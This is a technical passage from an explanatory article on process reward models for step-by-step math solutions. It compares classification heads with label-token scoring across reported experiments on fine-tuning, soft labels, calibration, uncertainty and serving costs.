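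These benefits are only inferred for step scoring, because the experiments used image models. The closest equivalent to those experiments would be a PRM trained on school mathematics and tested on Olympiad problems or legal reasoning. If the test problems resemble the training data, the image results give less reason to expect a gain.

### Feature distortion in reward models

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They froze the backbone in one version and fine-tuned it together with a randomly initialised head in another.

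A third version kept the original output layer next to the new head. The head learned from preferences, while the output layer learned to make the preferred responses more likely. The combined loss was

$$L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha L_{\text{text}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$ in the experiments below. Because both layers use the same hidden states, the text loss discourages changes that would harm the model's ability to write.

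Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on preferences like those in the training data, then on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness:

| Training comparisons | Frozen backbone (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Fine-tuned with text loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 / 68.8 | 66.1 / 65.1 | 69.0 / 71.9 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.6 | 68.8 / 70.3 | 71.5 / 78.7 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 66.4 | 72.1 / 73.4 | 73.2 / 79.8 |

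With 8,000 comparisons, the fine-tuned model did better than the frozen one on familiar data but worse on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test, as expected if fine-tuning distorts pretrained features. By 40,000 comparisons, the fine-tuned model was ahead on both. The paper also overstates the evidence at 8,000 by describing fine-tuning as worse on unfamiliar data in general. On MT-Bench, the other unfamiliar test, the fine-tuned model scored 67.7% and the frozen one 67.6%.

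If step scoring follows the same pattern, distortion matters most when a team has only a few thousand labelled solutions and less when it trains on all of PRM800K. Protecting pretrained features also has limits. The frozen model's accuracy on familiar preferences rose by only 1.6 points with fifty times as much data, so the original features were not enough for the task.

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, make a similar point about their reward head, which sits next to the output layer of a 551-million-parameter model. They expect the original hidden states to be poor for predicting rewards, so they let the backbone change. To protect the model's writing, they add a penalty that pulls each weight towards its pretrained value. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which can make a pretrained model forget more.

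### Keeping a language-modelling loss

The text loss improved Yang and colleagues' reward models at every data size, with the largest gains on unfamiliar tests. On HHH-Alignment, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was between 6.4 and 8.4 points. Part of that gain could come from the head, which had two layers in the version with the text loss but was linear in the ordinary version.

Another test removes this difference. With linear heads on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, adding the text loss raised the average on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 76.3% to 79.5% after training on 400,000 comparisons, and from 68.2% to 78.3% after training on 40,000. Much of the second gain came from reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. But label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident predictions, also raised reasoning accuracy, to 79.7%. The ordinary model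 may have trained badly on the reasoning tasks, so the gain can't all be attributed to the text loss.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to better-preserved features and less overfitting. But the text loss also gives the model a second way to learn from the preferred responses, and the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't separate these effects.

A label-token scorer keeps the output layer, but it does not automatically get this protection. If its loss covers only the label positions, training does not directly optimize it to predict ordinary text. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM this way. A head trained with a text loss may therefore preserve more of the model's language ability than label-token prediction without one.

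Cobbe and colleagues found that a language-modelling loss also helped verifiers of whole mathematical solutions. They mixed original and sampled solutions equally, repeating each original 100 times because there were 100 samples for each. In a separate test, starting the verifier from the model that had learned to write solutions worked slightly better than starting from the general pretrained model. Both results suggest that learning to write solutions can help a model judge them.

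Lightman and colleagues later trained their outcome reward models in much the same way, but without the language-modelling loss or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also trained for only one epoch. They report that most other settings made little difference, but they don't compare training with and without the language-modelling loss, so their choice is not evidence that the loss is useless. Their models had also already trained on a large amount of mathematical text, which may have provided some of the same benefit.

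All these results on language-modelling losses concern whole responses or solutions. A team building a PRM could test such a loss with either readout by adding correct solutions to the training data and applying the loss to them. Applying it to every labelled solution would be riskier, because the model would also learn to write incorrect steps such as "12 + 2 = 15".

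## How does the choice affect labels, calibration and running a scorer?

The choice between a head and label tokens affects the software more than what the scorer can do. Both can learn from soft labels and produce extra outputs, and the same methods recalibrate both. But label tokens with hard labels work with ordinary language-model software, while a head needs custom code. A scorer that also writes critiques has to keep its output layer.

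### Soft and hard labels

Wang and colleagues used hard labels for Math-Shepherd "for the sake of convenience", to fit a standard language-model pipeline. They did not find that hard labels work better.

Hard labels can be badly wrong. Hugging Face's TRL documentation page *PRM Trainer* includes a test problem about a class of 45 students. The first step of the solution claims that a third of the class is under 11 "because 11 - 1/3 = 7". This is nonsense, since a third of 45 is 15, but the step is labelled correct. A model trained on Math-Shepherd data also classifies the step as correct, which the documentation presents as a success. If the label came from sampling, one continuation out of eight reaching the right answer by chance would have been enough to produce it.

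A soft label keeps more of the information. Suppose 60% of the continuations from a step reach the right answer, so its label is $y = 0.6$. A label-token scorer can use this label if the loss weights the two log-probabilities:

$$L = -\big[y\log p(+) + (1-y)\log p(-)\big].$$

As with hard labels, this loss equals a head's loss if the softmax covers only the two label tokens. A softmax over the full vocabulary adds $-\log M$, where $M$ is the total probability of the two label tokens.

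For a step with a soft label of 0.6, the two-token softmax has its lowest possible loss, 0.67, when the score is also 0.6. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.98. Because the loss cannot reach zero for such a step, a higher training loss than with hard labels does not mean that the scorer is worse.

Training label-token prediction on soft labels requires a custom loss function, because ordinary training software stores one token ID per position and cannot store a soft label such as 0.6. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains its baseline scorer with such a loss, using soft labels and the tokens "Yes" and "No".

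A team that can't change the loss can draw the label at random each time it trains on the step, choosing "+" with probability 0.6. This gives the same loss on average, but with more noise. It works best when labels are only training targets, because random labels that are also part of the text become input for later steps.

A head with one output and a sigmoid can train directly on a soft label such as 0.6. A head with two outputs may not, because the usual classification loss takes a whole-number class. According to Hugging Face, TRL's trainer accepts "booleans or floats" as labels, but its example uses a two-class head. Before training on soft labels, a team should check that the software doesn't round them or cut off the decimals. Cutting off the decimals would turn 0.6 into 0.

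In *FROM STATIC TO DYNAMIC*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on about 200,000 solutions with soft labels. They argue that labels near 0.5 give weaker gradients, so uncertain steps have less influence. This is only partly right. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is $s - y$, where $s$ is the score and $y$ is the label. A label of 0.5 therefore limits the size of the slope to 0.5, whereas with a hard label it can approach 1. But at a score of 0.9, a label of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.4 and a label of 1 gives −0.1, so the uncertain label has four times the effect.

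Soft labels are also estimates. If the true chance of success is 0.6, the fraction of 16 continuations that succeed has a standard deviation of 0.12. Ma and colleagues therefore sampled more continuations where the result was less certain. They used about 20 for steps whose estimated chance of success was between 0.4 and 0.6, and about 7 for steps below 0.2 or above 0.8.

### A second score for eventual success

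The correctness of a step and the chance of success from it can differ, so a single score can't express both. BiRM, from Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, has a separate linear head for each. The idea comes from A*, a search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. BiRM scores a partial solution as

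$$f = g + \beta h,$$

where $g$ combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, $h$ is the predicted chance of reaching the right answer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 produced the correctness labels. Chen and colleagues used several kinds of label for the chance of success, including hard and soft labels from eight continuations per step. Both heads are trained with squared error, which works directly with fractional labels.

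In best-of-N tests on three sets of mathematics problems, BiRM averaged 61.0% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 59.9% for a PRM with only the correctness head. The figures were 68.3% and 66.3% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 54.1% and 51.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both scorers use heads, so these results don't test the choice of readout. The gain may come from the second kind of label as well as from combining two scores.

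Label tokens could also give both scores. A designer could use "+" and "-" for correctness and a second pair of tokens for eventual success, with a separate softmax over each pair. The ordinary full-vocabulary loss would not work at a single marker, because the two correct labels would share one probability distribution, and one could rise above 0.5 only if the other stayed below it. Using two markers per step would solve this, much as PathFinder-PRM predicts its two error types at separate positions.

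### A score with its own reliability

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* uses both readouts in one model, BetaPRM. The two-token score for "Yes" and "No" gives the predicted chance of success, $\mu$. A linear head at the same marker gives a positive number $\kappa$, the concentration, which is high when the prediction should be reliable. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or U-shaped curve over the possible chances of success, with standard deviation

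$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For two steps that both score 0.8, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.20, and a concentration of 63 gives 0.05.

The model learns from the number of successful continuations instead of their fraction. Its main loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predicted distribution gives to the observed count. A case with only two continuations and $\mu = 0.5$ shows how this trains the concentration:

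| Observed result | Probability if $\kappa = 1$ | Probability if $\kappa = 99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.375 | 0.253 |
| One succeeds | 0.250 | 0.495 |
| Neither succeeds | 0.375 | 0.253 |

When the predicted success rate is one half, high concentration gives the lower loss if half the continuations succeed, and low concentration does if all or none succeed. With only one continuation, the probability of success is $\mu$ whatever the concentration, so a model trained with this loss can't learn reliability from a single yes-or-no label per step. The method needs the original counts, and the BetaPRM team knew of only one public data set that reports them, VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which has 16 continuations per step. A second loss term penalises high concentration when the prediction is far from the observed fraction.

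The team compared BetaPRM with its soft-label baseline on reasoning about images. The second column shows BetaPRM's average gain over four benchmarks when choosing among 16 solutions, and the other two show how well each scorer classified individual steps:

| Backbone | Best-of-16 gain (points) | Baseline, step F1 | BetaPRM, step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 1.29 | 61.90 | 61.90 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.46 | 60.69 | 61.85 |
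| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.37 | 61.54 | 60.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.66 | 62.23 | 62.91 |

BetaPRM chose better solutions than the baseline in the best-of-16 comparison but was hardly better at finding wrong steps. That gain in solution quality can't be credited to the new loss alone, because the selection rule also changed. The baseline picks the solution with the highest average score, while BetaPRM subtracts a penalty for uncertain steps, with two settings chosen from a small grid.

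The reliability estimate can also save computation. In another test, the system began with four solutions and stopped if one was reliably ahead. Otherwise it took a competing solution, cut it at a weak or uncertain step and sampled new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, and accuracy rose on all four benchmarks with both backbones tested.

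A plain score $\mu$ can also give a cruder measure of uncertainty, $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is highest when the score is 0.5. Using the baseline scorer with this measure gave accuracies 0.7 to 3.6 points lower than BetaPRM's. BetaPRM also used fewer tokens in seven of the eight cases in the paper's table. The exception was Qwen on OlympiadBench, where BetaPRM used 928,000 tokens against 915,000, although the paper reports that it used fewer in every case.

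A classification head could do this with two outputs, one for the score and one for the concentration. Label tokens could in principle do it without a new layer. If $\alpha = e^{z(+)}$ and $\beta = e^{z(-)}$ are the parameters of a Beta distribution, then its mean $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ is the two-token score and its concentration is $\kappa = \alpha+\beta$. The gap between the logits gives the score, and their overall level gives the reliability. But language-model training does not determine that level, so the starting concentration would be arbitrary.

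### Is a score of 0.8 right 80% of the time?

A scorer is calibrated if its scores match how often steps are good, so 80% of the steps that score 0.8 should be good. A scorer can rank steps perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Poor calibration matters most when software compares scores with a fixed cut-off or multiplies them.

"Good" here means whatever the labels mean. Suppose the chance of success after a step is $q$. With eight continuations, the chance that its hard label is 1 is

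$$1-(1-q)^8.$$

For the wrong pen step, where $q$ is 1/8, this comes to 0.66. A scorer perfectly calibrated to these hard labels would give 0.66 to a false step that usually leads to the wrong answer. With soft labels, the target would be 0.125. Neither a classification head nor label-token prediction can correct for labels that don't measure whether a step is correct.

Renormalising over two tokens can also change calibration if training has not yet moved nearly all the probability to the labels. If "+" has a probability of 0.40 and "-" has 0.10, the two-token score is 0.80. If much of the remaining 0.50 is on words such as "correct", the plain probability of 0.40 is too low as a verdict on the step. If the remaining 0.50 is on text that continues the solution, the 0.80 comes from comparing two tokens that are each less likely than a continuation, and there is no particular reason to expect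 it to match how often such steps are right.

Renormalising over two of three labels discards the third label's probability. If the code leaves out neutral, probabilities of 0.6 for positive and 0.1 for negative give a score of 0.86.

Training with cross-entropy gives no mathematical reason to expect one readout to be better calibrated than the other. For both, the loss is lowest when the score equals the share of good labels among similar steps. Either can still become overconfident by overfitting its training data.

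The mix of good and bad steps matters too. Suppose a calibrated scorer learned from equal numbers of each, and a step scores 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the scorer then moves to a setting with nine good steps for every bad one, and the steps are otherwise similar, the odds should be 36 to 1, which is a score of 0.97. A team can correct this with a few labelled steps from the new setting by fitting two numbers, $a$ and $c$, in

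$$s' = \sigma(az + c).$$

For a head, $z$ is its logit, and for label tokens it is the difference between their two logits. If $a$ is positive, the steps stay in the same order. Whole solutions also stay in the same order if each is scored by its lowest step score, but their order can change if the step scores are multiplied.

### The 20% threshold

The scorer that Lightman and colleagues trained on PRM800K was slightly miscalibrated in favour of positive labels. They noticed this when they used it to label steps for training smaller models. To compensate, they marked a step as wrong if its negative label had a probability above 20%. A step with probabilities of 0.70 for positive, 0.05 for neutral and 0.25 for negative would count as wrong.

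They call the threshold arbitrary and do not report the size or cause of the bias. The training data favoured solutions with wrong answers, which alone would more likely make a scorer too strict. They also had no version with a classification head, so the bias is not evidence against label tokens.

Even with a calibrated scorer, it can make sense to reject steps that have more than a 20% chance of being wrong. This threshold minimises the expected loss if missing a wrong step is four times as bad as rejecting a good one. A team should therefore calibrate the scores first, then set the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is.

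### Can a label-token scorer tell when it is wrong?

Ye and colleagues tested whether measures of uncertainty can identify a judge's mistakes. The judge was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, prompted to say whether a step contains an error, with no training on step labels. The test used 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 were wrong.

Their method, CoT Entropy, has the judge write ten critiques of each step, each followed by "yes" or "no". It renormalises the probabilities of those two words after each critique and combines them into one probability, $p$. The uncertainty is the entropy

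$$H = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.20 when $p$ is 0.95. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty than a right one:

| Measure of uncertainty | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 |
| Difference in meaning between responses, MiniLM | 0.661 |
| Difference in meaning between responses, NV-Embed | 0.616 |
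| Random numbers | 0.521 |
| Average log-probability of the generated text | 0.408 |
| P(True) | 0.329 |

CoT Entropy did best, but only slightly better than comparing the meaning of the responses. P(True), in which the judge assesses its own verdict, did worse than chance. Reversing its ranking would give 0.671, almost as high as CoT Entropy, so it did contain information about mistakes.

The judge was weak. When it wrote critiques, 77.4% of its verdicts were right, while always answering "no error" would have scored 88.9%. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so the experiment does not show whether a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time.

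A head could use the same method if the model keeps its output layer. The model would write ten critiques, and the head would score the step again after each one. Training several heads on one backbone and measuring their disagreement takes less compute. Duan and colleagues did this when choosing which solutions to label.

### Memory and computation

The main avoidable waste with label tokens is computing logits that nobody uses. With the 152,064-token vocabulary of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 1,000-token solution has 152 million logits, which take up 608 megabytes at four bytes each. A batch of 16 such solutions takes up 9.7 gigabytes. The logits from a head with two outputs take up only 8 kilobytes per solution, even if the head runs at every token.

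Applying the output layer only at the markers avoids most of this overhead. For 20 steps, the full set of logits then takes 12 megabytes. At test time the software needs only the two label rows, so the overhead is about the same as for a head. Training with the full-vocabulary loss still requires every logit at each marker.

The output layer also takes about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the model only scores steps, a designer can save this memory by converting the label rows into a head, as vLLM does for Qwen3-Reranker. The backbone accounts for most of the memory and computation in either case.

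### Scoring while a solution is being written

With either readout, a separate PRM can score each new step during a search. Because the model is causal, the software can store its intermediate results for earlier steps and process only the new one. If the labels are part of the text, the software must also select which label sign to store after each step.

The readouts differ more when one model both writes and scores. A classification head can use the same hidden state as the output layer. At the end of "4 × 3 = 12", the output layer predicts the next line while the head scores the step. Label tokens can't share this position as easily, because a probability of 0.9 for "+" leaves only 0.1 for the text that should come next. The software can add a marker, read the score there and remove the marker before the model continues. This adds one token per step.

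### Fine-tuning services and software

Some fine-tuning services accept only pairs of prompts and replies and don't let customers add layers. Customers can still train a label-token scorer by using "+" or "-" as the reply, but they can't train a classification head. They can also give soft labels by repeating a step, for example with six copies labelled "+" and four labelled "-".

The service must also return token probabilities, or the customer gets only a label, not a score. If it returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, the less likely label may be missing. This matters little when the other label has a high probability. For example, if "+" has a probability of 0.97, the two-token score must be between 0.97 and 1. The customer may also have to send a separate request for each step, because many services return probabilities only for text the model generates.

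Among open-source tools, TRL's PRM trainer is built for classification heads. Hugging Face recommends a token-classification model and sets a default limit of 1,024 tokens for the problem and solution together, so long solutions may lose their last steps unless the user raises the limit. Label-token prediction with hard labels doesn't need this trainer. The trainer is also experimental, and according to Hugging Face's *Experimental* page, such features can change or disappear in any release without warning, and production systems should not rely on them.

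vLLM can run both kinds of scorer. vLLM's *Reward Usages* lists Math-Shepherd, which uses label tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which uses a head. For Math-Shepherd, the user has to supply the numbers of the marker and label tokens. The numbers in the documentation's sample command, such as 123 and 456, are placeholders, and copying them would select the wrong tokens. For Qwen's scorer, vLLM's code already contains the marker number, the two classes and the softmax, so the user only has to put the markers in the text.

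With label tokens, vLLM's code selects the label-token columns and then the marker rows, which makes the output small. But it seems to do this after computing logits for the whole vocabulary at every position, so the selection would not save the memory described above.

### Why written critiques need the output layer

A model needs its output layer to write a critique, because only that layer provides the logits for choosing each token. If a two-class head replaces the layer, the model can produce two numbers at each position but no text. A label-token scorer keeps the output layer, and a model with a head can keep it too. BiRM, for example, has its original output layer as well as its two heads.

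Training on step labels alone can harm the model's writing, including its critiques, even if the designer keeps the output layer or restores the original one after training. To address this, the designer can include written critiques in the training data, or train the scorer with LoRA and switch off the added matrices whenever the model writes. The second option preserves the original model's writing exactly, but the software then has to process the text again with the matrices switched on before it can score the step.
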